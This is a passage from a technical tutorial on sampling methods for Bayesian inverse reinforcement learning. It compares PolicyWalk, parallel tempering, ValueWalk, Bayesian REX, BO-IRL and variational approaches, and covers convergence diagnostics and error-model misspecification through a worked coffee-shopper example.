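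6. Move to R′, and to its optimal policy, with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)). Otherwise stay at R.
7. Go back to step 3, and return the current R after enough repetitions.

Steps 4 and 5 save most of the computation. For a fixed policy, Q-values are linear in the rewards, so the algorithm can update them quickly and plan again only when the optimal policy changes. The new policy usually differs little from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

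In the shop where the shopper can store one jar, a jar costs 7.1 and gamma is 0.9, so buying is worthwhile if v, the value of drinking the coffee, is above about 7.9. A chain that moves v from 10 to 9 and then to 8 doesn't need to plan again. When it proposes 7, step 4 gives buying a Q-value of −4.2 and waiting −3.8. Buying is no longer optimal, so the algorithm has to find a new policy.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. In a 16-state problem, they also compared the samples with the rewards that produced the same path, and the two distributions looked very similar. However, they plotted the rewards of only two states, so the plot could miss separate modes in the other fourteen.

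Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, were less successful with the same approach. They found that the starting point mattered most and sampling improved on the initial reward only slightly, though consistently. They got the best results by starting from Ng and Russell's solution, while random starts generally did worse. A chain that has run long enough shouldn't depend on its starting point, so theirs may not have explored the whole posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis themselves blamed a restrictive prior.

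### What the rapid-mixing theorem covers

A chain *mixes rapidly* if the number of steps it needs to get close to its target distribution grows no faster than a power of the size of the problem. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly if the prior is uniform, with the reward of each of the N states between −Rmax and Rmax, and Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. PolicyWalk then gets within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² × log(1 / ε).

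The proof uses a result on nearly concave functions that Applegate and Kannan published in 1993. Take any two rewards and draw a straight line between the logarithms of their posterior probabilities. If the log-posterior never dips more than b below such a line, the number of steps is at most proportional to

N² × Rmax² × a² × e^(2b) × log(1 / ε)

where a is the steepest rate at which the log-posterior changes. A valley between two modes is a dip of this kind, so b limits how deep the valleys can be. Every Q-value lies between −Rmax / (1 − gamma) and Rmax / (1 − gamma), and the proof adds up N of them, as if the record had one action for each state. This gives

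b = 2 × beta × N × Rmax / (1 − gamma)

If Rmax is proportional to 1/N and beta is fixed, N cancels out. The log-likelihood then stays within a constant range however many states there are, so the theorem doesn't cover posteriors whose valleys deepen as the problem grows. The constant e^(2b) can still be enormous. If beta is 1, gamma is 0.9 and Rmax is 1/N, then b is 20 and e^(2b) is about 2 × 10^17.

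Ramachandran and Amir argue that small rewards are not really a restriction, because multiplying them by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. But the softmax likelihood depends on beta times the Q-values. If the observer divides all rewards by 10, the likelihood describes a much less reliable agent, unless the observer also multiplies beta by 10, which returns b to its old value.

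Without the restriction on Rmax, the bound grows exponentially with N. With ten states, gamma at 0.9 and beta × Rmax equal to 1, b is 200 and the factor is e^400, a number with 174 digits. This is an upper bound, so PolicyWalk may still be fast, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the result doesn't hold when the number of states is infinite.

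The theorem also doesn't cover the full softmax likelihood, because Ramachandran and Amir treat its denominator as a constant. The log-likelihood is then beta times the sum of the observed actions' Q-values. Optimal Q-values are convex in the reward, so this sum is convex too, and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. The posterior therefore favours rewards at the limits of the prior.

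If we count only immediate rewards, the shopper's refusal has a Q-value of 0. Without the softmax denominator, it adds nothing to the log-likelihood, while the purchase adds 2 × (v − 8), which rises until v reaches 10. A value of 10 is then about 22,000 times as probable as 5, although the full softmax formula puts the peak at 5. With many states, a convex function can have local peaks at several corners, so some of the modes that Ramachandran and Amir considered typical may come from the missing denominator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this likelihood "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. With the denominator restored, the log-likelihood would still stay within a constant range when Rmax is proportional to 1/N, so a similar theorem would hold.

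### How a chain gets stuck

Suppose the shopper makes one choice in ten at random, and the observer sees her buy at 8 five times and refuse at 2 five times. After one observation of each choice, the ends of the range were about 17.1 times as probable as the middle. After five of each, the ratio is 17.1 to the fifth power, or about 1.5 million.

A chain that moves v up or down by 1 has to cross this valley to get from one mode to the other. Starting from 0, it takes about 13 million steps on average to reach 10. An observer who stops after 100,000 steps will almost certainly have seen only one mode, and won't be able to tell from the samples that another exists. More data has made sampling harder, although the two modes are still equally probable. The theorem's factor e^(2b) would be about 2 trillion here, so the bound is loose, but the chain is still far too slow.

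Larger jumps would solve the problem for a single parameter. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw every proposal from the prior, whatever the current reward is, so their chain could jump straight from 0 to 10. But with many parameters, such jumps rarely land in a mode. If a mode covers a fifth of the range of each of ten parameters, only about one jump in 10 million will hit it.

Another solution is to make the valley shallower. If the observer raises the likelihood of the ten choices to the power 1/5, the ends are again only 17 times as probable as the middle, and the chain needs about 430 steps instead of 13 million to get from 0 to 10. But the samples then come from the flattened posterior, which gives the middle too much probability. *Parallel tempering* uses flattened posteriors to move between modes while still sampling from the original posterior.

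### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering was introduced independently by Geyer in statistics in 1991 and by Hukushima and Nemoto in physics in 1996, according to *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026). The method runs several chains at once, each using the likelihood raised to a different power t, from 0 (which leaves only the prior) to 1 (which gives the true posterior). Physicists call the chains with t below 1 "hot" and the one at t = 1 "cold". Neighbouring chains occasionally exchange their current rewards.

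In the pseudocode below, L is the likelihood and R[i] is the current reward of chain i:

```
choose powers 0 = t[0] < t[1] < ... < t[M] = 1
draw a starting reward R[i] from the prior for each chain i

for round = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each chain i
        propose a reward R' near R[i]
        ratio = prior(R') * L(R')^t[i] / (prior(R[i]) * L(R[i])^t[i])
        set R[i] = R' with probability min(1, ratio)

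    if round is even, use the pairs (0,1), (2,3), ...
    if round is odd,  use the pairs (1,2), (3,4), ...
    for each pair (i, i+1)
        ratio = (L(R[i]) / L(R[i+1]))^(t[i+1] - t[i])
        exchange R[i] and R[i+1] with probability min(1, ratio)

    record R[M]
```

For the shopper, two chains are nearly enough: a hot one with power 0.2 and a cold one with power 1. Suppose the cold chain is at v = 0 and the hot chain is at v = 10. Both values have the same likelihood, so the algorithm always accepts an exchange, and the cold chain reaches the other mode without crossing the valley. If the hot chain is instead at v = 3, the algorithm accepts an exchange less than once in a thousand attempts, so the cold chain rarely receives an improbable value. The exchange rule keeps every chain's long-run distribution correct, and the observer uses only the samples from the cold chain.

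If the powers are spaced too widely, neighbouring chains have very different distributions and rarely exchange rewards. A common measure of efficiency is the rate of *round trips*, in which a reward travels from the coldest chain to the hottest and back. *Quantifying the Speed-Up from Non-Reversibility in MCMC Tempering Algorithms* (2025) gives a formula for this rate, which implies that, under certain assumptions, neighbouring chains accept just under 40% of proposed exchanges at the best spacing.

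The order of the exchanges matters too. The pseudocode alternates between even and odd pairs, a scheme that Okabe and colleagues introduced in 2001. A reward that has just moved to a hotter chain then gets a chance to move to an even hotter one in the next round. If the algorithm chose the pairs at random, the reward would often go straight back. *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (2019) proves that the alternating scheme always produces more round trips than the random one. As the number of chains grows, its rate approaches

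1 / (2 + 2Λ)

where Λ is roughly the sum of the rejection rates between neighbouring chains. If Λ is 3, there is one round trip every eight rounds. With random pairs, the rate falls to zero as the observer adds chains.

Tempering can still miss a narrow mode. Suppose two modes each hold half of the posterior probability, but one is a tenth as wide as the other in each of ten directions. At a power of 0.2, the narrow mode holds about one part in 100 million of the flattened distribution, so the hot chain will almost never find it. Extra chains at intermediate powers help rewards move between the distributions, but only after some chain has found the narrow mode. Each extra chain also requires more computation for planning.

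### Sequential Monte Carlo and many starting points

*Sequential Monte Carlo* also flattens the posterior, but it moves a whole population of rewards through the different powers instead of running a chain at each. The observer draws perhaps 1,000 rewards from the prior and raises t from 0 to 1 in stages. Each stage has three steps:

1. Give every reward a weight equal to its likelihood raised to the power (new t − old t).
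2. Draw a new population of the same size, picking each reward with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Move each reward a few MCMC steps, so that copies of the same reward spread out.

With the shopper's ten choices, raising t from 0 to 0.2 gives values at the ends of the range 17 times the weight of those in the middle. The population of sampled rewards gathers at both ends while the valley between them is still shallow, so no sample has to cross it later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a version of this method to update estimates of an agent's goals as it moves.

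Multiplying the average weights also gives an estimate of the average likelihood, which the observer needs to compare error models. However, each redrawing changes the group sizes slightly by chance. With a small population, an entire mode can disappear, and the MCMC steps are unlikely to bring it back.

It is simpler to run many ordinary chains from widely dispersed starting points. This is a good way to find the modes, because some chains will end up in each one if the starts cover the range well. But the number of chains in a mode does not measure its probability, so the observer has to estimate that by other means. Suppose the shopper bought at 8 five times and refused at 2 only four times. A high v now requires four lapses and a low v requires five, so about 95% of the posterior is in the high mode. Yet if the starting points are spread evenly, roughly half the chains will end up in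 each mode and stay there, and pooling their samples would give the two modes about equal probability.

### ValueWalk and cheaper steps

All these methods need the likelihood of a great many rewards, and in a large environment each one can require expensive planning. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by proposing Q-values instead of rewards. Finding the Q-values for a reward requires planning, but finding the reward for a set of Q-values takes one line:

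R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − gamma × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In the two-state shop, buying has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state where the best Q-value is 19. The reward for buying must therefore be 10 − 0.9 × 19 = −7.1, which is the negative of the jar's price.

For each proposal, ValueWalk calculates the rewards in this way, then uses them to find the prior probability and the Q-values to find the likelihood. It also multiplies the prior by a correction factor, because equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference in practice.

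The calculation is simple enough for the computer to find the posterior's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the gradient to make long moves that the chain is still likely to accept. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape where more probable points are lower, gives the ball a random push and follows its path.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients. They measured how many seconds each method took per effective sample, which is the amount of correlated output that is as informative as one independent draw.

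| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Using gradients accounts for a factor of about 13 in this speedup, and working with Q-values accounts for another factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods produced matching posteriors.

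This speed doesn't help much with separate modes. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's landscape, the low-probability region between two modes is a hill that the ball has to climb. For the shopper's ten choices, a standard random push from the bottom of one basin carries the ball over the hill only about once in 10 million attempts. ValueWalk explores a single mode or a ridge quickly, but it can get stuck in one mode, as PolicyWalk can, and the number of effective samples from that mode doesn't show whether another has been missed. ValueWalk's way of calculating the posterior works with any MCMC algorithm, though, so an observer could combine it with parallel tempering.

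ValueWalk also works with continuous states, where a neural network or another adjustable function supplies the Q-values. On three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander, it took between 2 and 19 hours.

### Changing the evidence to avoid planning

Another way to avoid planning is to use a different kind of evidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings of demonstrations. The probability that a person prefers path j to path i is

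exp(beta × R(j)) / (exp(beta × R(i)) + exp(beta × R(j)))

where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of the two paths. The observer can add up these totals without knowing which policy is optimal or how the environment works.

Brown and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games. They first trained a neural network to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers, called features, and then froze the network. The reward of a screen is a weighted sum of its features, and MCMC samples only the weights. Since the features of each demonstration never change, they could add them up once and reuse the totals for every proposal. With 66 comparisons between 12 demonstrations, they drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample with standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

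In all five games tested, a policy trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best demonstration. In Breakout, it scored 391 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The samples also revealed a policy that exploited errors in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted reward, 103, because it made the game last longer. But its predicted reward was below −1,557 in 5% of the samples, and its true score was 0. On small grids, standard Bayesian IRL did better than Bayesian REX when it had more than five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX did better with ranked suboptimal ones.

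The likelihood of the rankings is a softmax over total rewards that are linear in the weights, so its logarithm is concave. With a fixed beta and a log-concave prior, the posterior can't have separate modes. Brown and colleagues also scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which can create separate modes. Suppose there are two features, and the rankings contradict each other about the first and contain no information about the second. Without scaling, the posterior has a ridge along which the first weight is near 0 and the second can have any value. After scaling, the second weight must be near 1 or −1, so the posterior has two separate modes.

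Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning by learning the likelihood from other tasks with known rewards. To estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward, their method looks at what agents did under similar rewards:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σ K(distance from (s, a) to (s_j, a_j)) × K′(distance from R to R_j) / Σ K′(distance from R to R_j)

Each sum runs over the training examples j, and K and K′ are bell-shaped weights that shrink with distance. The method doesn't assume softmax choice, so the estimated likelihood can have any number of peaks. Mandyam and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on the true reward and its equivalents as the data grow, if the training rewards cover the range of possible rewards well enough.

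With few training rewards, the method can merge two modes. Suppose the observer has records of only two other shoppers, one with v = 9 and one with v = 1. The first buys at 8 in 90% of cases and refuses at 2 in 5%, while the second buys at 8 in 5% and refuses at 2 in 90%. A candidate value of 5 is equally far from both, so the method averages their behaviour and gives each of the two observed choices a probability of 0.475. The product is 0.23, compared with about 0.045 at v = 9 or v = 1. The estimated posterior therefore peaks at 5, although a real shopper with that value would hardly ever make either choice. Mandyam and colleagues used between two and four training rewards in their experiments.

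The method also works less well when the reward has many parameters. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 separate rewards, it found the goal but assigned wrong rewards to some other squares. For a simulated sepsis treatment task, Mandyam and colleagues compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features before inferring the reward. With fewer than 1,000 observed actions, their method sampled rewards that led to policies at least as good as those from AVRIL, a faster approximate method.

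### Searching for modes instead of sampling

Balakrishnan and colleagues search for rewards that fit well instead of sampling from the posterior. Their method, BO-IRL, builds a statistical model of how the likelihood varies with the reward parameters. At each step, it evaluates the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best fit so far, allowing for uncertainty about regions it hasn't tried. This requires far fewer rounds of planning than a random walk.

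Such a model usually assumes that similar parameters have similar likelihoods, but equivalent rewards can have very different parameters. BO-IRL therefore compares rewards by a number ρ:

ρ = exp(R(expert's path)) / (exp(R(expert's path)) + Σ exp(R(random path)))

The random paths have the same starting point and length as the expert's. If the expert's path earns 3 and two random paths earn 1 and 2, ρ is 0.67. A reward function that adds 5 to all three totals gives the same ρ. Potential shaping adds the same amount at the start of every path, and the amount it adds at the end shrinks towards zero as the paths get longer. Reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore have almost the same ρ on long paths. With several expert paths, BO-IRL calculates a ρ for each and compares the whole list.

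Balakrishnan and colleagues ran BO-IRL and Bayesian IRL on a grid and on a model of the road network in Borlänge, Sweden. Bayesian IRL's samples gathered near the true reward and missed other regions that fitted equally well. With a uniform prior, those regions should also have had high posterior probability, which suggests that the chain had not reached them. BO-IRL found several such regions. To match the expert's performance, it needed an average of 16 iterations on the grid and 2 on the road network, while Bayesian IRL needed 631 and 98. But BO-IRL succeeded in only 70% of the grid runs, compared with 80% for Bayesian IRL.

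In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the rewards that fitted the demonstrations well formed several disconnected regions. One parameter set how close the gripper had to get to the target to earn a reward. BO-IRL first found a reward with a small distance, which matched the purpose of the task. It later found one with a large distance, which fitted the demonstrations better but led to worse policies. An observer who kept only the best fit would have discarded the small-distance reward, even though it was the better explanation.

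BO-IRL shows where the likelihood is high, but not how much of the posterior probability each region contains. A wide region with lower likelihood can contain more probability than a narrow region with higher likelihood. Some of the regions may also contain equivalent rewards, which the observer should not count as separate hypotheses.

### Fitting a distribution with one peak

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The standard method maximises

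(average of log P(D | R) when R is drawn from q) − KL(q, prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from another distribution. Maximising this quantity also minimises the divergence from q to the posterior.

This divergence heavily penalises q for giving probability to rewards that are nearly impossible under the posterior. Suppose the posterior for v has two equal bell-shaped modes at 1 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bell curve that matches only the mode at 9 has a divergence of 0.69. One with the same mean and standard deviation as the whole posterior has a divergence of about 11, because it gives a lot of probability to values between the modes. The method therefore tends to fit one mode and miss the other, and the starting point may decide which one it fits. If it fits the mode at 9, the observer would see a confident estimate of 9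 and no sign that values near 1 are equally probable.

Chan and van der Schaar applied variational inference to IRL in Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which trains two neural networks together. The first outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the second outputs a single estimate of the Q-values. The training objective favours Q-values that make the observed actions probable, a reward distribution close to the prior, and agreement between the two networks. To measure agreement, AVRIL subtracts gamma times the next action's Q-value from the current action's Q-value and computes how probable the result is under the first network's reward distribution.

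AVRIL never has to plan and needs only a record of states and actions. This makes it suitable for medical data, where experimenting on patients would be unethical. It took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. But because it ties the reward distribution to a single set of Q-values, it also understates the uncertainty within a mode. Bajgar and colleagues found its posterior much too narrow.

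Q-based variational IRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, represents uncertainty about the Q-values as a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. For each state and action, a neural network gives the Q-value's mean and standard deviation, along with a list of numbers used to calculate its correlation with other Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A Gaussian can represent that ambiguity as a long, narrow ridge.

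To get from Q-values to rewards, the method has to compute the maximum of several Gaussian quantities, which is not Gaussian. It uses Clark's 1961 approximation, which takes the quantities two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The method can then compare the rewards with the prior without drawing samples. Its posterior came close to ValueWalk's on small grids, and it can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games.

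However, a Gaussian has only one peak. Bajgar and colleagues mention that a transformation could make the distribution lopsided or change the weight of its tails, but this would not add a second mode. The training objective also differs slightly from the standard one, because it scores each observed action by its average probability over the whole Gaussian. A Gaussian for v with mean 5 and standard deviation 4 gives the purchase at 8 and the refusal at 2 a probability of about 0.2 each, since high values of v explain the purchase and low values explain the refusal. The method may therefore fit a wide Gaussian that covers both modes and the improbable values between them, instead of settling on one mode. The observer would at least see that v is very uncertain, but would wrongly consider 5 the most probable value.

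### Choosing a method

The best sampling method depends mainly on how many parameters the reward has, how much computation planning takes, and whether the error model can produce separate modes.

| Method | When to choose it | What happens to separate modes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation on a grid of values | The reward has one to three parameters | All appear in the right proportions if the grid is fine enough |
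| PolicyWalk | The environment is small and known | The chain can stay in one mode |
| ValueWalk | There are more states or parameters, and accuracy matters more than speed | It explores each mode quickly but rarely crosses a deep valley |
| Parallel tempering | Several modes are likely and the observer needs their probabilities | The cold chain moves between them, though it may miss very narrow ones |
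| Sequential Monte Carlo | Many processors are available, or the observer is comparing error models | The population can hold several at once but may lose small ones |
| Many dispersed starts | The observer wants a first look at which modes exist | It finds them but does not give their probabilities |
| Bayesian REX | People can rank demonstrations | Its likelihood produces only one, but scaling the weights can create more |
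| KD-BIRL | Records exist for many similar tasks with known rewards | It can represent them but may merge them if the known rewards are sparse |
| BO-IRL | Planning is very expensive and the reward has few parameters | It finds separate regions but does not give their probabilities |
| AVRIL | There is only a fixed record, and speed matters more than accurate uncertainty | It reports one at most, with too little uncertainty |
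| Q-based variational IRL | The state space is large and one mode is likely | It reports one hump, whatever the posterior's shape |

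## Checking the samples and the error model

Samples can mislead an observer for two reasons. The sampler may have missed part of the posterior, which a longer run or a better method can fix. The error model may also be wrong, in which case even perfect samples describe the wrong posterior and more computation doesn't help.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

The usual check on MCMC samples is to run several chains and compare them. A statistic called *R-hat*, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, does this for one number at a time, such as v. Suppose there are M chains with N samples each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be N times the variance of the chains' means. Then

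R-hat = √( ((N − 1) / N × W + B / N) / W )

If all the chains have explored the same distribution, their means agree and R-hat is close to 1. If they have settled in different places, B is large and R-hat is well above 1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and using the samples only if R-hat is below 1.01. They found that R-hat can fall below the traditional threshold of 1.1 well before the chains have converged.

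For the earlier shopper, who makes one choice in ten at random, buys at 8 five times and refuses at 2 five times, the posterior has two modes. In the low mode, v has a mean of about 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The high mode is its mirror image, with a mean of about 9.3. If four chains are split evenly between the modes, R-hat is about 10. But if all four start near 0, they stay in the low mode and R-hat is about 1.00, even though they have missed half of the posterior.

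*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) reports the same failure in an experiment where all five chains started in the same one of two modes. Even an improved version of R-hat indicated convergence after 4,100 steps, although no chain had yet reached the other mode.

Spreading the starting points makes this less likely. If each chain is equally likely to end up in either mode, four chains all land in the same one with probability 1/8, and eight chains with probability 1/128. If a mode attracts only a tenth of the starting points, the observer needs 29 chains for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got their best results by starting from Ng and Russell's solution, but if every chain starts there, R-hat can't reveal a mode elsewhere.

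Other tests also use the height of the posterior at the sampled points. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example in which four chains were stuck in one mode and R-hat indicated convergence, but a test by Dixit and Roy showed that the samples had missed 88% of the distribution. Height is informative in the shopper's case because samples from the low mode alone are twice as dense there as the full posterior is. However, the observer needs another method to estimate the full posterior's height before noticing this, and that method must have found the high mode.

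R-hat can also fail to flag chains that have the same mean but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version uses the ranks of the samples and also compares the chains' spreads. It detects this problem, but it can't detect a mode that no chain has visited.

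### Sorting chains into groups

When R-hat is high, the chains may be in separate modes, or they may be moving too slowly through a single mode. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) calculate R-hat for every pair of chains and link two chains if the value is below a threshold such as 1.05. Linked chains have probably explored the same mode. An isolated chain has either found a mode of its own or failed to mix. If all the chains are linked, they may have explored the whole posterior or just one mode, so this method, like R-hat itself, can miss modes that no chain has visited.

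Every mode needs at least two chains for this to work. If M modes are equally likely to attract each of n chains, the average number of isolated chains is

n × (1 − 1/M)^(n − 1)

With two modes, this is 0.5 for four chains and 0.06 for eight. But each extra chain also adds some risk of a failure unrelated to separate modes.

One of Gu and colleagues' test problems resembles the example of the shopper who lapses. They generate 300 data points from two straight lines, then fit a single line with an error model that tolerates outliers. The fitted line can follow either half of the data, in which case the error model treats the other half as errors.

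Once the observer has sorted the chains into groups, R-hat becomes useful again within each group. *Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics* (2023) uses this procedure, with at least two chains per group and an R-hat threshold of 1.01.

In IRL, the observer should also compare the choices that the chains predict. Two chains at different points on a ridge can have a high R-hat yet predict the same choices, whereas the shopper's two modes predict opposite choices at a price of 5. Calculating R-hat for the predicted choice probabilities separates disagreements that change the predicted choices from those that don't, at least for the situations the observer thinks to include.

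### Estimating the probability of each mode

The number of chains in a mode depends on where the chains started, so the observer has to estimate each mode's *mass*, which is the prior times the likelihood, summed over the region around the mode.

*Bridge sampling* does this by comparing the samples from a mode with a simple distribution g, such as a bell curve fitted to them. If q is the prior times the likelihood, counted as 0 outside the mode, one version of the estimate is

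mass = (average of √(q / g) over draws from g) / (average of √(g / q) over samples from the mode)

If g matched the mode's shape perfectly, q / g would equal the mode's mass everywhere. When the match is imperfect, the two averages correct for the difference, but the estimate becomes unreliable if g and the mode barely overlap. For the earlier record of five purchases and four refusals, the high mode has 17 times the mass of the low mode, so it holds about 95% of the posterior.

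*Stacking* instead weights groups of samples by how well they jointly predict choices that the observer held back. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, 2020) runs many chains to find as many modes as possible, then stacks them. The resulting weights are not posterior probabilities. For the same nine choices, stacking gives the high mode a weight of only about 56%. This is because it uses the mixture of the two modes that best predicts a single choice, and the high mode predicts five of the nine choices well while the low mode predicts four.

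If v is fixed, 95% is the right answer under the model with lapses. But if the shopper's taste changes from day to day, the mixture will predict her choices better. Yao gives a similar example where the model is wrong and stacking predicts better than the exact posterior. A large gap between stacking weights and posterior probabilities is therefore a reason to doubt the error model.

### Testing the method on simulated agents

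Observers can't check their inferences against a real person's true reward, but they can with a simulated agent. *Simulation-based calibration* has four steps:

1. Draw a reward from the prior.
2. Simulate an agent with that reward, using the assumed error model.
3. Infer the posterior from the simulated behaviour, and record where the true reward ranks among the samples.
4. Repeat this many times.

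If the sampling is correct, every rank is equally likely, so a 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time, and the same holds for other levels.

Bajgar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. They drew each square's reward from a bell-shaped distribution and simulated five demonstrations of five steps each, with beta at 2. They counted how often 90% intervals contained the true rewards and the expert's true action probabilities. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each method's predicted policy was from that of ValueWalk, their reference MCMC method.

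| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 0 |
| Q-based variational IRL | 90% | 91% | 0.21 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | 0.25 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its main setting on ten other grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. Q-based variational IRL had accurate intervals, but its predicted policy was almost as far from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's was, so good coverage does not mean a method has found the right posterior.

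Good coverage is also fairly easy to achieve. The demonstrations could visit at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the observer learned little about many of the rewards. A method that ignored the behaviour and returned the prior would have perfect coverage, because the true rewards came from it.

The test did not target separate modes, and checking only a 90% interval can miss them. The earlier example posterior has equal modes at 1 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance has a 90% interval from −1.6 to 11.6, which almost always contains the true value. Its 50% interval runs from 2.3 to 7.7 and contains the true value less than 1% of the time. Checking intervals of several widths would therefore reveal the problem.

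Overall coverage can also look right when a method misses a mode that rarely appears. If the lapsing shopper gets one offer at 8 and one at 2, and v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, she buys at 8 and refuses at 2 in only about 2% of simulations. A method that always missed the high mode in those cases would give a wrong answer in about 10 of 1,000 simulations, which would barely change the overall coverage. The observer should look separately at simulated records that resemble the real one. Among these contradictory records, where she buys at 8 and refuses at 2, the true v should be in the high mode half the time.

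### Comparing predictions with the record

A calibration test like this one uses the same error model to simulate the agents and to infer their rewards, so it can't show whether the model describes real people. In a *posterior predictive check*, the observer draws rewards from the posterior, simulates new choices in the same situations, and checks whether the simulated choices look like the recorded ones.

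The original record contains one purchase at 8 and one refusal at 2. Simulations reproduce both choices about 5 times in a million under softmax choice with beta at 2, and about 3% of the time when the model includes lapses. The check therefore rejects softmax choice but gives only weak evidence against the model with lapses.

The result changes when she makes each choice five times. The model with lapses still gives two distinct modes, and a good sampler will find both. But under either mode, five of her ten choices were lapses, all in the same direction, and fewer than one in a million simulations produce that pattern. Perhaps the jar at 8 was a better brand, or her need for coffee varied. Both modes then assume the wrong process behind her choices, and the observer should revise the error model before using either.

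An average, such as the share of offers she accepts, can match even when the pattern of her mistakes does not. Useful features to compare include the worst mistake, whether mistakes come in runs, and whether the agent turns back halfway through a plan. The observer can also compare early choices with late ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on modelling human error assumed a fixed policy, which is wrong for someone still learning.

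The posterior was fitted to the observed behaviour, so a good match between simulated and observed behaviour supports a model less strongly than a bad match counts against it. The check also can't distinguish between equivalent rewards, or between a planner and reward and the same pair with both signs reversed, because they predict the same behaviour.

### How a wrong model hides a second mode

A wrong error model can make an observer nearly certain when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the shopper buys at 8 on five days in a row and later refuses at 2 on two separate days. An observer who treats lapses as independent finds a value of 10 about 6,500 times as probable as a value of 0. But if her lapses come in spells, and one spell would cover all five purchases, the two values are almost equally probable, with 0 slightly ahead. The observer who assumes independence sees only one mode in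 the posterior, and R-hat is close to 1.

The two refusals at 2 in this record are a warning, because their joint probability is only 1 in 400 if v is 10. An observer who looked only at the five purchases would have missed them.

*Human irrationality* describes an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations with many kinds of irrational agent, wrongly assuming softmax choice caused far more error in the inferred reward than the irrationality itself.

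### Which errors in the model are harmless

No error model of human behaviour is exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is which errors in the model change the conclusions.

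In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the agent's policy exactly under the assumed model. They then ask whether this reward leads to the same decisions as the true one. Their answers depend on the model:

- **Softmax choice, to find the best policy.** The inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The exact probabilities don't matter.
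- **Softmax choice, to rank all policies.** The ranking is right if only beta is wrong. Any other error can change it.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** A wrong weight on randomness leaves the ranking right, but any other error can change it.
- **Perfect choice.** No error is harmless.
- **A wrong discount factor or transition rule.** None of these models can guarantee even the right optimal policies.

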